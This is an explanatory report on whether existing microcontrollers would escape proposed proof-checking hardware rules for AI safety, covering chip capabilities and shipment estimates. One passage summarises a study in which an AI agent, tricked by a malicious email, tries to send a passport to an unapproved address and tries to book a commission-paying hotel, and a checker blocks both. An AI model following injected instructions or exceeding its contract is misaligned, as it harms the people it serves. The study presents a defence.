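# Existing microcontrollers as a chip supply outside proof-checking rules

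## What is proof-checking hardware, and why do chips already made matter to it?

Proof-checking hardware is computing equipment that performs a physical action only after a mathematical check confirms that the action complies with a written rule. Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Steve Omohundro, head of Beneficial AI Research, proposed it in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023) as a safeguard against very capable artificial intelligence and people who would use it to do harm. Under their scheme, DNA synthesisers, military drones and other dangerous machines would stay idle until the check succeeded.

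A law requiring proof-checking hardware would most naturally apply to chips made after it took effect. By then, factories would have made many billions of chips without it. A large share of these are microcontrollers, the small computers that run washing machines, thermostats and car windows. A *legacy chip* is a working chip made without proof-checking hardware before a rule required it. The rule's strength depends partly on how many legacy chips remain and how long people could keep using them to make devices without proof checks.

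### The microcontroller

A microcontroller is a small, cheap computer on one chip that runs a fixed task inside a device. It combines parts that a desktop computer spreads over several chips: a processor, a permanent memory that holds the program, a much smaller working memory, and input and output pins. The chip uses the pins to read sensors and switch motors, valves or heaters. Most microcontrollers also contain timers, and converters that turn a voltage into a number. The simplest sell for a few US cents each in bulk, and ordinary ones cost from tens of cents to a few dollars.

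A phone processor runs a full operating system and many programs at once, relies on gigabytes of separate memory, and costs tens of dollars or more. An AI accelerator, such as a graphics processing unit (GPU) in a data centre, performs huge numbers of multiplications in parallel to train and run large AI models, and the leading ones cost tens of thousands of dollars. Inspectors could in principle count the leading accelerators, because a few companies design them and customers gather them in large buildings. Microcontrollers are harder to count because they come from many makers, pass through distributors in reels of thousands, and end up in ordinary goods all over the world.

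### From proofs to hardware

The proposal starts from proof-carrying code, which is software that comes with a machine-checkable proof that it meets a stated specification. The recipient runs a checker on the proof before running the program. The computer scientist George Necula introduced the idea in the late 1990s, at first for modest guarantees such as type safety, which rules out certain confusions between kinds of data.

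The scheme depends on proofs being quick to check even when they are hard to find. The search can be very hard because the number of candidate proofs grows exponentially with the length allowed. For checking, Tegmark and Omohundro point to Metamath, a formal mathematics system with a checker that is only 300 lines long and runs in time proportional to the length of the proof. An untrusted AI can therefore do the searching, while people have to trust the checker and the specification, both of which they control under the proposal.

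A proof attached to a program restrains nobody, however, if the machine also runs programs without one. Tegmark and Omohundro therefore add the *provable contract*, which is secure hardware that allows a physical action only after checking that it complies with a formal specification. The hardware may check a proof, a cryptographic signature, or a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing the evidence behind it. They call equipment under such a contract "provably compliant hardware", another name for proof-checking hardware. Their examples include a lock that opens if and only if someone uses the correct key, and a GPU that cannot run code without a proof.

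The hardware also has to resist an owner who wants to remove the check. Tegmark and Omohundro call for sensors that detect tampering and for "zeroisation", the automatic erasure of cryptographic keys when tampering occurs. This tamper resistance is the main thing legacy chips lack. Many ordinary microcontrollers have enough computing power to verify a signature, and some could probably run a small proof checker, but their owners can generally load a different program that omits the check.

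### A DNA synthesiser with a check inside

A DNA synthesiser builds a strand one chemical letter at a time, as a small computer opens valves in a set order. Tegmark and Omohundro list it among the machines that should not operate without a proof of safety. They do not describe the internals, but their definitions imply roughly the following sequence.

A customer submits a sequence together with a credential. In the simpler version, the credential is a digital signature from a body that has reviewed the sequence. The secure chip inside the synthesiser checks that the signature belongs to that body and matches that exact sequence, and only then releases the instructions to the valves. The valves stay shut if the signature is missing or if someone has changed even one letter since the review. In the more ambitious version, the customer supplies a proof that the sequence satisfies the machine's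 specification, and the chip verifies the proof step by step.

In both versions the check sits between the order and the valves, so it still works when an attacker has taken over the laboratory's network or deceived its staff. A supplier that screens orders on its website checks them much earlier, and anyone who controls a synthesiser directly can avoid that screening.

The ambitious version needs a formal definition of a harmful sequence, and nobody has one. The researcher Zac Hatfield-Dodds raised this problem in the discussion under Goldhaber and Omohundro's *Provably Safe AI* (2024), an essay on how to carry the programme forward. He asked what specification for a biology laboratory would block unsafe outcomes without also blocking the research of Kevin Esvelt, a biologist who works on securing DNA synthesis. Signatures avoid this problem because human reviewers make the judgement, as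 biosafety committees do now. The hardware then guarantees only that a review took place, which is a weaker guarantee but one that engineers could plausibly provide.

Neither version has any effect on a synthesiser whose valves answer to an ordinary microcontroller.

### A duty that falls on sellers

Tegmark and Omohundro compare their policy with drug approval, in which a company must satisfy a regulator before it sells a medicine. For AI, "all providers of sufficiently powerful hardware" would have to ensure that their products run only code that has a proof of compliance. They want to place the responsibility on those who sell and deploy the technology. In their account, chip factories would not sell GPUs without provable safety checks.

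A chip that costs fifty cents is hardly "sufficiently powerful hardware", so this duty might not cover even new microcontrollers. But Tegmark and Omohundro also want physical security requirements for dangerous equipment, to prevent rogue DNA synthesis and rogue robot attacks, and such equipment needs a controller. Makers who follow the rule will use a proof-checking controller, but anyone trying to evade it needs one that works without the check, and every legacy microcontroller is a candidate.

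Such chips remain in three places once a rule takes effect:

- The *installed base* consists of all microcontrollers inside devices in use.
- The *loose stock* consists of chips outside any device: unsold, held in reserve, or already salvaged.
- Discarded equipment holds the rest, in drawers, scrapyards and landfill. *Salvage* means taking working chips out of it to use them again, and the *usable share* is the fraction of discarded microcontrollers that people could collect, reprogram and make to work in a new device.

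Chips move between these places as companies build, sell and scrap devices, and some chips fail. Engineers measure the failure rate in FIT (failures in time), the number of failures per billion device-hours.

Tegmark and Omohundro say nothing about recalling, retrofitting or replacing hardware already in use. They write that critical infrastructure needs to run on provably compliant hardware, which implies an enormous replacement programme, but they give no schedule for one. On cost, they only ask rhetorically whether human survival is worth \$1 trillion, or \$50 trillion, when world output was about \$105 trillion in 2023. Their closing list of research problems includes AI programs that expire on a set date, processors that work only in permitted places, and processors that stop without a steady supply of digital tokens. Each of these needs a feature that the manufacturer builds in. None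 of the six questions they answer at the end concerns older equipment.

They come closest when they discuss AI models that anyone can download. They observe that, with today's infrastructure, malicious people can run such models "on whatever hardware they can get access to", and ordinary political or corporate processes cannot stop them. They propose a new infrastructure but don't say what happens to the old one while the new one spreads.

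The omission matters more because the argument for the scheme relies on Gödel's completeness theorem, which says that any statement that holds in every model of a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. On this argument, if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, and a sufficiently powerful AI may well find that way. One such property is that no synthesiser anywhere will produce an unreviewed sequence. This is false, and so can't be proved, as long as people can build synthesisers around legacy chips. The scheme can guarantee how a particular machine behaves, but a guarantee about the world would also have to account for the machines outside the scheme.

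### Omohundro on the transition

Omohundro has since written more directly about old equipment. In 2024, he and Ben Goldhaber predicted that AI would rapidly replace today's insecure software with provably correct versions, but wrote that replacing insecure hardware "will be a much larger project". Replying to a critic of formal verification that August, Omohundro agreed that the transition to provably safe technology would be very challenging and might bring great hardship and loss of life. He expected a period in which older systems, not designed for verified safety, would be open to attack.

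In the discussion under the 2024 essay, one commenter thought that even with strong AI assistance the programme would take five to ten years and an effort the size of the Manhattan Project, and worried especially about upgrading physical infrastructure. Omohundro replied that AI systems would do most of the work, but he called the human response the great unknown and suspected that large changes would come only after AI had caused disasters. He also cited Sinkclose, a newly disclosed flaw in AMD processors going back to 2006. Press reports said the flaw affected hundreds of millions of chips and described the deepest infections as virtually unfixable.

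Nearly all of this treats legacy hardware as something to protect, such as an old power-grid controller that an AI could break into. *Regulating AGI*, a later essay by Omohundro, suggests a partial remedy that leaves the chips in place. Some memory chips have a fault called Row Hammer, in which certain patterns of access flip neighbouring bits and so defeat security measures. The essay suggests that advanced AI could write software that provably never produces those patterns. An owner who wants protection would gladly install it, but someone who keeps an old chip because it doesn't check proofs has no reason to. The software also doesn't reduce the supply of such chips.

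The later essay does touch on supply. Omohundro repeats that hardware costs much more to change than software, and he concedes that people with free access to untracked computers, GPUs and phones can run and modify any AI models they like. He proposes controlling actions instead of computation. Social media sites, cloud companies and makers of drones and robots could demand a verified record of origin before they accept an AI's output or commands, and some security methods need only part of the hardware to be trustworthy. That could work well where a harmful act requires somebody else's system. But a self-contained device that its owner built from old parts may never need one, so controlling it would depend on whatever rules governments devise for older chips and for the materials such devices consume.

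### Proof-checking in late 2026

Proof checking has moved faster in software than in hardware. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) applies the idea to AI agents, programs that use tools such as payment and booking services on someone's behalf. Each time the agent calls a tool, it must supply a proof that the call respects an agreed contract. A program called the Airlock works out the statement that needs proving, checks the proof, and carries out the call only if the proof is correct. In the paper's example, a family hires a travel agency's agent under a contract that sets a budget of 2,000 euros, requires a hotel rating of at least 7 out of 10, and allows the passport to be sent only to the designated consulate. The agent tries to book an unrated hotel that pays the agency a commission. Later, after reading a malicious email, it tries to send the passport to an unapproved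 address. Both calls fail because the statements the agent would have to prove are false.

This is the step from proof to permission that Tegmark and Omohundro described, but the Airlock is software in a sealed-off environment, not a special chip. The parties confirm which version is running by remote attestation, a cryptographic method of identifying the software on a distant machine. The guarantee also requires that the agent can reach the outside world only through the tools in the contract. Ciliberto and colleagues can enforce that restriction on a program they host themselves, but no one can enforce it on every device that contains a microcontroller.

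Other recent work applies proofs to chip design. In *CktFormalizer* (2026), an AI agent writes circuit designs and, for selected ones, proves that the circuit gives the same outputs as its formal specification for all inputs and execution steps that the assumptions cover. Lean, a widely used proof-checking program, verifies the proofs. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes a longer process, from specification towards silicon, in which Lean covers the first step and other tools cover later ones. The three checkers in the process gave conflicting results twice before the team reconciled them. Such methods could help engineers build a trustworthy proof-checking chip, since a flaw in its circuits would undermine every check it made. But a chip with a proven design will still run any program its owner loads, unless the design includes a check that prevents this.

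Some of the technology needed for proof-checking hardware is already on sale. Tegmark and Omohundro cite Apple's Secure Enclave, a protected region of the company's chips that stores keys and performs encryption, and Intel's similar Software Guard Extensions. These protect secrets and computations, but they do not require a proof of safety before a motor turns or a valve opens. The research literature shows no chip on sale that does. The literature is weak evidence of what is on the market, though Goldhaber and Omohundro's discussion also suggests that no such chip is available. Hatfield-Dodds bet \$10,000 against a supporter's \$1,000 that by the end of 2026 nobody would have designed a mechanical lock with a formal proof that it cannot be picked and made at least three examples. The supporter later put his chance of winning below 10 per cent, because no relevant project combining physical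 and digital security had started in the preceding six months.

If a lock is still too hard, a law requiring proof-checking controllers in every dangerous machine probably won't come soon. Until such a law takes effect, nearly every microcontroller made adds to the stock of legacy chips.

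## What can an ordinary microcontroller do, and what is beyond it?

A legacy microcontroller can run almost any machine that repeats a measured, timed procedure, such as a pump, an oven, a motor or a small aircraft, but it cannot run a large AI model. The stock of old chips therefore matters mainly for the risk that somebody builds a dangerous machine without a proof check, and very little for the risk that somebody runs a dangerous AI on unsupervised hardware. The two risks combine when an AI on a larger computer works out what a machine should do and a cheap microcontroller carries it out.

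### Typical specifications

The simplest microcontrollers are 8-bit parts, which handle numbers eight binary digits at a time. One of them, the ATmega328PB, executes up to 20 million instructions per second at 20 MHz and has 32 KB of permanent program memory (flash) and 2 KB of working memory, according to Microchip's product page, *ATMEGA328PB*. Atmel's *Atmega328p full datasheet* (2016) gives the same figures for the closely related chip on the Arduino Uno, a popular hobby board. The MSP430G2553, a smaller part that *From Compression to Deployment* (2026) uses to test very small neural networks, has 512 bytes of working memory and no circuit for multiplication.

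The ESP32-S3, made by the Chinese company Espressif, is a common 32-bit microcontroller. *Oído* (Varela Sánchez and Martín-Coello Juárez, 2026) describes a module that combines the chip with an antenna and extra memory, and that sold in September 2026 for \$5.19 singly or \$3.41 each in reels. Many other makers build their 32-bit chips around processor designs from the British company Arm. For two of the common designs, *te-comp* (Ngo, 2026) gives typical clock speeds of 160 to 400 MHz, with 128 to 512 KB of working memory and 512 KB to 4 MB of flash.

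The most capable recent microcontrollers include a neural accelerator, a block of circuits that performs a neural network's multiplications in parallel. STMicroelectronics' *Product overview* for the STM32N6 lists the accelerator's speed as 600 billion operations per second. The chip keeps its program in separate flash memory, and the test board in *Is Low Power Enough?* (Lee, Fonseca and colleagues, 2026) had 64 MB of it.

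| Part | Clock speed | Working memory | Flash | Neural accelerator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATmega328PB (8-bit) | 20 MHz | 2 KB | 32 KB | None |
| ESP32-S3 module (32-bit) | 240 MHz, two cores | 512 KB on the chip, 8 MB beside it | 16 MB | None |
| STM32N6 (32-bit) | 800 MHz | 4.2 MB on the chip, 32 MB beside it on the test board | 64 MB on the test board | 600 billion operations per second |

STMicroelectronics introduced the STM32N6 only in late 2024, so chips of this class can make up only a small part of the existing stock.

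### Machines within reach

Most control work is a short loop in which the chip reads a sensor, compares the reading with a target and adjusts an output. A heater warms up over seconds or minutes, so ten corrections a second are plenty, which gives a 20 MHz chip 2 million clock cycles for each.

Flight stabilisation is much more demanding, because a four-rotor drone tips over unless something keeps correcting the speed of each motor. At 400 corrections a second, the same chip has 50,000 cycles for each correction. It has no circuits for decimal arithmetic, so it does this in software at very roughly 100 cycles an operation, which leaves time for several hundred operations per correction.

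Open-source projects show that ordinary microcontrollers can control model aircraft, 3D printers and laboratory pumps. Early versions of ArduPilot, a widely used autopilot, flew model aircraft and multirotors on an 8-bit chip with 8 KB of working memory. The developers later moved to 32-bit chips because new features needed more than the 8-bit chip could provide. Marlin, a program that runs many 3D printers, began on 8-bit chips and still supports them. It heats the nozzle, coordinates several motors and reads the limit switches. The Poseidon laboratory syringe pump uses an Arduino board to turn the motors that push the syringes.

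A pin can supply only a few hundredths of an ampere, so instead of powering any of this equipment directly, the chip switches a transistor or driver circuit that carries the larger current. It sets the power by turning the current on and off very quickly and varying the share of time it is on. Microchip's 8-bit part has ten outputs dedicated to this technique and eight inputs for measuring voltages. STMicroelectronics also builds motor-control timers into the STM32N6, whose 800 MHz processor is faster than the job needs.

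Microcontrollers can also communicate by radio, provided that the messages are short. Lee and colleagues attached the same long-range, low-speed LoRa radio to an STM32N6 and to a slower chip with no accelerator, and both could transmit through it. At the radio's nominal rate, a 5 MB photograph takes about half an hour to send, while a 2 KB result takes less than a second.

The 2 KB chip and the 4.2 MB chip are close substitutes for much of this work, so a count of the controllers available for devices without proof checks can't exclude old 8-bit parts as obsolete.

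### Why a large AI model does not fit

A language model consists mostly of weights, which are numbers set during training. A model with 8 billion weights is small by current standards. Developers often compress each weight to 4 bits, or half a byte, which brings a model of this size to about 4 GB. That is nearly 8,000 times the 512 KB of working memory in a common 32-bit microcontroller, about 2 million times the memory of the 8-bit part, and more than 900 times the on-chip memory of the STM32N6.

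An owner could keep the weights in cheap external storage and read them as needed, but this would be slow because a conventional model uses nearly all its weights to produce each token (a word or piece of a word). Varela Sánchez and Martín-Coello Juárez measured the ESP32-S3 reading 3,800 MB per second from working memory on the chip, 89 from the extra memory beside it, and 32 from flash. At the flash rate, reading 4 GB takes about two minutes, so a reply of 100 tokens would take about three and a half hours. The actual time would probably be longer, since the module cannot hold 4 GB of flash and a memory card would probably be slower.

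The arithmetic would take less time than reading the weights. At the processor's peak rate of about eight multiplications per clock cycle, one core could do the arithmetic for a token in roughly four seconds. Larger devices face a similar limit. *Edge Deployment of Small Language Models* (2025), which compares several kinds of processor, treats memory bandwidth as a primary bottleneck. A faster processor or an added accelerator therefore helps little if reading the weights is still slow.

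### Linking many chips

One chip has too little memory for the model, but about 8,000 ordinary chips could together hold it in their on-chip memory, with no room left for the calculation. *Does synthetic pre-training pay off on a microcontroller?* (2026) measured about 36 millijoules for an image classification that took an ESP32-S3 about 0.14 seconds, or about a quarter of a watt. At that power, the 8,000 chips holding the model would draw about 2 kilowatts, while a laptop can run it on some tens of watts.

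The links between the chips are a harder problem than the power. *Split CNN Inference on Networked Microcontrollers* (Lu, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) describes dividing an image-recognition model among boards that were each too small to run it. The boards had 600 MHz processors and communicated over wired Ethernet through a PC that coordinated the work.

| Boards | Computing | Communicating | Total per image |
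|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 15.4 s | 27.6 s | 43.0 s |
| 8 | 7.1 s | 49.8 s | 56.9 s |

Adding boards halved the computing time but made the whole system slower. This result somewhat exaggerates the difficulty, because Lu and colleagues used a simple communication scheme and did not try to optimise it. Short waits seem to matter more than raw bandwidth. The three boards exchanged only about 4 MB per image, which their links could nominally carry in well under a second. In another test, three identical boards took 9.8 seconds with no added delay, and at least 42 seconds when the team added delays of 5 to 20 milliseconds before each exchange.

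Chips designed to work together can do far better. *Distributed Inference with Minimal Off-Chip Traffic for Transformers on Low-Power MCUs* (Bochem, Jung and colleagues, 2024) simulated eight research microcontrollers joined by links that carry 500 MB per second. Together they ran a 42-million-weight language model 26 times as fast as one chip did, because each could keep its share of the current layer in its own memory and no longer had to fetch weights from outside. But the chips were simulated, their links were unusually fast, and the model was about 1/190 the size of the one in the example above. Bochem and colleagues call models with billions of weights infeasible on such devices.

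Extra memory reduces the number of chips needed but doesn't make the idea practical. If each ESP32-S3 module used its additional 8 MB, about 500 modules would be enough, and each could read its share of the weights in a tenth of a second. Under Bochem and colleagues' scheme, however, all the chips must combine their results twice in every layer. Llama 3.1 8B, a typical model of this size, has 32 layers, so the chips would have to combine results 64 times per token. At 10 milliseconds a round, waiting alone would take more than half a second per token, and combining results from 500 chips would take several exchanges per round. Somebody might build such a machine as a stunt, but a second-hand computer would be cheaper and better.

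Claims of large gains from clusters of cheap chips deserve suspicion until someone measures them. The hobby project ruvllm-esp32 once advertised a 48-fold speed-up. Its developer now says that figure came partly from simulations on an ordinary computer, and projects a four- to fivefold gain from five chips, which has not yet been tested on hardware.

### The best small models of 2025 and 2026

Microcontrollers can run small AI models, and the best of these models improved quickly in 2026. The largest language model on an ordinary microcontroller appears to be esp32-ai, which has 28.9 million weights and produces 9.88 tokens per second on an ESP32-S3. TechRadar's *The next age of LLMs?* reports that its developer, known as slvDev, released it in late July 2026 and ran it on a \$10 board.

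Its design works around the bandwidth problem by storing about 25 million of the weights in a lookup table in flash, from which the chip reads only about 450 bytes per token. The part that does most of the calculation has 556,000 weights. The model writes simple children's stories, but it cannot answer questions or follow instructions, and the developer warns of "fluent nonsense" on other subjects.

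Other language models on microcontrollers are smaller. With Ngo's compiler, which translates a model into code for a particular chip, a model with 8.3 million weights runs on a 160 MHz microcontroller and writes stories at about one token per second. In *STEdgeFormer*, Sah (2026) redesigned a 4.12-million-weight model around the operations that the STM32N6's accelerator supports. It runs in 40 milliseconds, compared with 1,450 milliseconds for a version that runs some steps on the main processor. A standard language model of similar size made better predictions, but Sah could not deploy it on the chip because the accelerator does not support some of its operations.

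Speech recognition is more useful in practice. Varela Sánchez and Martín-Coello Juárez's program transcribes unrestricted English speech on an ESP32-S3 faster than people talk. Its two versions take 0.54 and 0.72 seconds for each second of speech, compared with 1.77 seconds for their first streaming version on the same chip. The more accurate of the two new versions gets about 7 per cent of words wrong on clear recordings.

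The accelerator makes the greatest difference in vision. Lee and colleagues ran a model on the STM32N6 that classifies 85.3 per cent of standard test photographs correctly, with the larger weights in external memory. The best model that fitted their comparison chip, a 192 MHz part without an accelerator, reached 62.0 per cent. When both chips ran the same object detector, the STM32N6 took 94 milliseconds per image and the other chip took 14.4 seconds. For STMicroelectronics' ordinary parts, *A Hardware-Aware Comprehensive Study of Edge Vision Deployment* (2026) lists times from 0.1 seconds for a very crude detector to about 9 seconds for a better one. Models designed for the accelerator can also be small. The detector in *STResNet & STYOLO* (2026) has 1.69 million weights.

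The speech result shows that better software can make an old chip more capable, so any list of what legacy chips can do will go out of date. The chips' memory sets a firmer limit. The 16 MB of flash on an ESP32-S3 module can hold about 32 million 4-bit weights, and esp32-ai already comes close to that.

### Phones, small computers and AI accelerators

Outside a data centre, capable models can run on phones, personal computers and single-board computers, which are complete computers on one small circuit board. Google's Gemma 4 family, released in April 2026, includes models with 2 to 31 billion weights, and *Using Vision Language Foundation Models to Generate Plant Simulation Configurations* (2026) describes the family as designed for such devices. At 4 bits per weight, the smallest model takes about 1 GB and fits easily in a recent phone's memory. *Seeing at the Edge* (2026) tests a model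 of about 2 billion weights that interprets both images and text. The model runs on a Raspberry Pi with an added accelerator and on Nvidia's Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer for robots.

Older personal computers can run much larger models, but slowly. *Capacity over TFLOPS* (2026) ran a medical language model with 27 billion weights on ordinary processors. A 2022 desktop processor produced 2.36 tokens per second and a 2018 laptop processor 0.62, so the paper recommends overnight work. Specialised chips are much faster. Willison (2026), in *Taalas serves Llama 3.1 8B at 17,000 tokens/second*, describes a chip with that 8-billion-weight model built into its circuits.

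A policy against running dangerous AI without supervision therefore has to cover AI accelerators, and removing every old microcontroller would barely help. But strict control of accelerators would not change the supply of controllers for pumps, motors and valves.

### Orders computed elsewhere

A machine's controller can follow a plan worked out on another computer. In 3D printing, a program on a personal computer converts the shape of an object into a long list of movements and temperatures. The printer's microcontroller reads the list a few lines at a time and carries it out, with no representation of the finished object. A very difficult design therefore doesn't need a more capable chip than a simple one, though its list is longer.

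The same division works over a radio link. Fast corrections have to stay on the machine, because a controller that adjusts its motors 400 times a second has only 2.5 milliseconds for each adjustment. Decisions about where to go or what to make can come from a distant computer, since they change slowly and take few bytes. A 20-byte command takes less than 10 milliseconds to send at the nominal rate of the LoRa radio in Lee and colleagues' tests.

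Commercial products already divide the work this way. Varela Sánchez and Martín-Coello Juárez note that many voice-controlled devices stream audio to a data centre for recognition. Espressif offers a framework called ESP-Claw for AI agents on its chips. Vocolife's *ESP32 AI Agent*, a brief summary of a press report, states that the chip handles sensing, tools and memory while the main language model runs elsewhere. In *Micro Language Models Enable Instant Responses* (2026), a small model on the device produces the first words of a reply and a much larger one in the cloud finishes it. That experiment used a single-board computer, but a microcontroller that only passes messages and switches outputs needs even less computing power.

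Proof-checking rules offer more protection if the check runs inside the machine that follows the plan than if it runs on the planning computer. A check inside the machine works whichever computer produced the plan. A finished plan is only a file, so anyone can copy it from the planning computer to a machine outside the scheme, which can then follow it without any connection.

A live connection gives the authorities more ways to intervene, because the company that runs the remote AI can refuse a request and a network operator can cut the link. Without a connection, the chip's own computing power limits how well a machine can interpret unfamiliar surroundings and change its plan. An 8-bit controller can still hold a course or a temperature, but it cannot recognise the contents of a camera image in any detail. An STM32N6 can recognise many objects in a fraction of a second, but deciding what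 to do about them is a much harder task.

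## How many microcontrollers are in devices and warehouses?

Manufacturers shipped roughly 24 billion microcontrollers in 2025, about three for every person alive. At the end of that year, about 100 to 180 billion ordinary microcontrollers were working inside devices, most likely around 140 billion. Another 5 to 16 billion were in factories, warehouses and stockrooms. "Ordinary" excludes the chips in bank cards, SIM cards and passports, which make up a third or more of all microcontrollers shipped but are little use for running a machine.

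The shipment figure comes from market research and could be wrong by a tenth or more. The other figures also depend on assumptions about how long products last and how much stock companies keep, so they show only the rough size of the supply.

### Shipments since 2012

The longest public series on annual microcontroller sales comes from the research firm IC Insights. Its *Microcontroller Sales Regain Momentum After Slump* (2015) gives 17.3 billion units for 2012 and 18.6 billion for 2014. *MCU Market Forecast to Reach Record High Revenues Through 2020* (2016) gives 22.1 billion for 2015, and *Microcontrollers Will Regain Growth After 2019 Slump* (2019) gives 28.1 billion for 2018.

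Published growth rates fill most of the gaps. For example, IC Insights' *Microcontrollers Get a Lift from Automotive After 2021 Rebound* (2022) reports that shipments fell 9 per cent in 2019 and rose 8 per cent in 2020, which gives about 25.6 billion for 2019 and 27.6 billion for 2020. It put 2021 shipments at 30.9 billion, which IC Insights (2022) raised to 31.2 billion a few months later.

For the years since 2021, public figures cover revenue and average price better than units. Dividing one by the other gives an approximate count.

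| Year | All microcontrollers (billions) | Smartcard chips | Ordinary microcontrollers | Basis for the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 17.3 | 9.4 | 7.9 | Published |
| 2013 | 16.0 | 7.4 | 8.6 | Growth rate |
| 2014 | 19.2 | 9.2 | 10.0 | Growth rate, after revision |
| 2015 | 22.1 | 10.6 | 11.5 | Published |
| 2016 | 21.3 | 8.8 | 12.5 | Growth rate |
| 2017 | 25.9 | 10.8 | 15.1 | Growth rate |
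| 2018 | 28.1 | 10.7 | 17.4 | Published |
| 2019 | 25.6 | 8.5 | 17.1 | Growth rate |
| 2020 | 27.6 | 9.2 | 18.4 | Growth rate |
| 2021 | 31.2 | 10.4 | 20.8 | Published |
| 2022 | 31 | 10.3 | 20.7 | Assumed |
| 2023 | 30 | 10 | 20 | Revenue divided by price |
| 2024 | 24 (21 to 27) | 8 | 16 | Revenue divided by price |
| 2025 | 24 (22 to 27) | 8 | 16 | Revenue divided by price |

These figures add up to about 343 billion microcontrollers over fourteen years, about 212 billion of them ordinary. Shipments in 2026 will probably exceed 26 billion. Yole Group's *Status of the Microcontroller Industry 2026* (2026) predicts that the market will grow by well over 10 per cent this year, although that forecast is for revenue rather than shipments.

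Annual shipment totals are less precise than they look. In February 2015, IC Insights expected shipments to grow 12 per cent that year, to about 20.8 billion units. By August, its *Microcontroller Unit Shipments Surge but Falling Prices Sap Sales Growth* (2015) had raised the forecast to 25.4 billion, and the firm later settled on 22.1 billion. More than eight months into 2018, its *MCUs Sales to Reach Record-High Annual Revenues Through 2022* (2018) projected 30.6 billion units for the year, 9 per cent more than the later figure.

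Long-range forecasts were less accurate. The 2018 projection put 2022 shipments at 43.8 billion, about 40 per cent above the level that seems likely. A regulator should therefore be wary of using industry growth forecasts to estimate the future stock of legacy chips.

### What the counts include

The unit total depends most on whether smartcard chips are counted. They made up about half of the microcontrollers initially reported for 2014 (9.2 billion of 18.6 billion) but only about a sixth of the revenue (\$2.6 billion of roughly \$15.9 billion). The average smartcard chip therefore sold for about 28 cents, and the average ordinary microcontroller for about \$1.40.

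Smartcards' share of units then fell to about 40 per cent in 2018. IC Insights expected it to fall to 32 per cent by 2022. The table above is based on an assumed share of one third for every year from 2019.

Yole Group, a French research firm, also counts secure chips. Its *Microcontroller Market Monitor* (2025) divides the market into high-reliability chips (used in cars, for example), secure chips, and general-purpose chips, which Yole calls "multimarket". The suppliers it lists include Espressif and Nordic Semiconductor, which specialise in microcontrollers with built-in radios.

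Market totals generally leave out small controllers that form part of a larger chip. A phone processor, a disk-drive controller or a Bluetooth earphone chip may contain several processors that do the work of a microcontroller, but its maker doesn't sell it as one. Manufacturers probably also make billions of these embedded controllers each year. Most would be awkward to reuse, because the surrounding chip does a specialised job and its maker often keeps the documentation private. The estimates below exclude them.

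The mix of ordinary chips has also shifted toward 32-bit designs. IC Insights expected 32-bit microcontrollers to outsell 4-bit and 8-bit ones for the first time in 2015. In 2012 the average 32-bit chip cost \$1.76, twice the average for all microcontrollers, but by 2018 the expected difference was nine cents. With such a small price difference, makers of cheap goods had little reason to keep using older designs. The existing stock therefore contains many billions of 32-bit chips as well as the 8-bit parts that run simple machines.

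### Checking the 2025 figure

The best public revenue estimates come from Omdia, a market research firm. Infineon (2025), the German company that leads the market, cites Omdia totals of \$28.0 billion for 2023 and \$22.4 billion for 2024. Heise's *Europe's microcontroller market leaders* gives Omdia's 2025 estimate as about \$22.1 billion, down 0.3 per cent, and Infineon (2026) reports the same percentage. A 0.3 per cent drop from \$22.4 billion would leave \$22.3 billion, so Omdia has probably lowered its 2024 total slightly.

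TechInsights' *McClean Report February 2025* (2025) forecast that the average price would fall by five cents in 2025, to \$1.01. Dividing Omdia's revenue total of \$22.1 billion by \$1.01 gives about 22 billion microcontrollers. This calculation combines two firms' definitions of the market because TechInsights did not publish a revenue total with its price. If Omdia leaves out some cheap chips that TechInsights counts, 22 billion is too low.

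Yole Group's figures give a higher answer. *Microcontrollers Enter a New Growth Cycle as the Market Targets US\$34 Billion* forecasts growth of 6 per cent a year from 2024 to 2030, which implies a market of about \$24 billion in 2024. In *China's Microcontroller Growth Driven by Increasing Supplier Base*, the firm expected prices to stay around 90 cents through 2029. Together these imply about 27 billion units in 2024, and probably a similar number in 2025, since Yole Group describes the market as sluggish until the end of that year. The table's figure of 24 billion units lies between the two results.

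Yole Group's forecast implies microcontroller revenue of about \$28 billion in 2023, close to Omdia's total. At Yole's average price of 93 cents, that is about 30 billion units.

*全球 MCU 市場格局* (2026), a survey of the world market by the trade magazine CompoTech Asia, attributes to Omdia a much larger revenue estimate of \$31.85 billion for 2025. That revenue would imply about 31.5 billion units at TechInsights' price. The survey gives the same 0.3 per cent decline and the same market share for Infineon as Infineon's own announcement, but its total is 44 per cent higher than the one Heise reports. It also puts worldwide shipments at 44.2 billion units, at an average price of 72 cents.

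Two checks suggest that these figures are unreliable. The magazine puts Microchip's 2025 revenue at \$5.42 billion, but the quarterly and annual results in Microchip (2026) imply about \$4.37 billion for that calendar year. The magazine's unit total also conflicts with its own prices. Even if every chip sold at the lowest price the magazine gives for its sector, the sector revenues would amount to only 43 billion units. At mid-range prices, they amount to about 20 billion, close to the estimate based on Omdia's revenue figure. Both calculations price smart-home chips like consumer chips and medical chips like industrial ones.

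CompoTech Asia explains why revenue estimates differ. Some firms count security chips and specialised automotive chips while others omit them, and one firm's \$36.4 billion estimate includes related software and development tools, which don't add to the stock of chips.

Stockpiling explains much of the apparent fall from 31 billion units in 2021 to about 24 billion in 2025, a period when electronics were spreading into more products. During the pandemic shortage, customers ordered more chips than they needed and prices rose sharply. Once supply recovered, they used up their reserves and bought fewer new chips. Omdia's revenue total fell by a fifth in 2024, and Yole Group attributes a significant temporary downturn to inventory cuts by equipment makers late that year. Production of finished devices probably changed much less than chip shipments did.

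The boom in AI hardware did not reverse the decline. Worldwide chip sales rose 26 per cent in 2025, according to *Global Semiconductor Market grows 26% in 2025 to \$796 billion* (2026), a release from the industry statistics body WSTS. Microcontroller revenue was flat that year and made up less than 3 per cent of chip sales.

### Microcontrollers inside devices

The installed base equals the chips shipped in each past year multiplied by the share still in service, added up over all years:

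Installed base = sum over past years of (chips shipped that year × share still in service)

The simplest version assumes that every product lasts exactly as long as the average for its type. If phones last five years, the microcontrollers in use in phones are those installed in phones during the past five years. Counting them only requires adding up a column of the shipment table.

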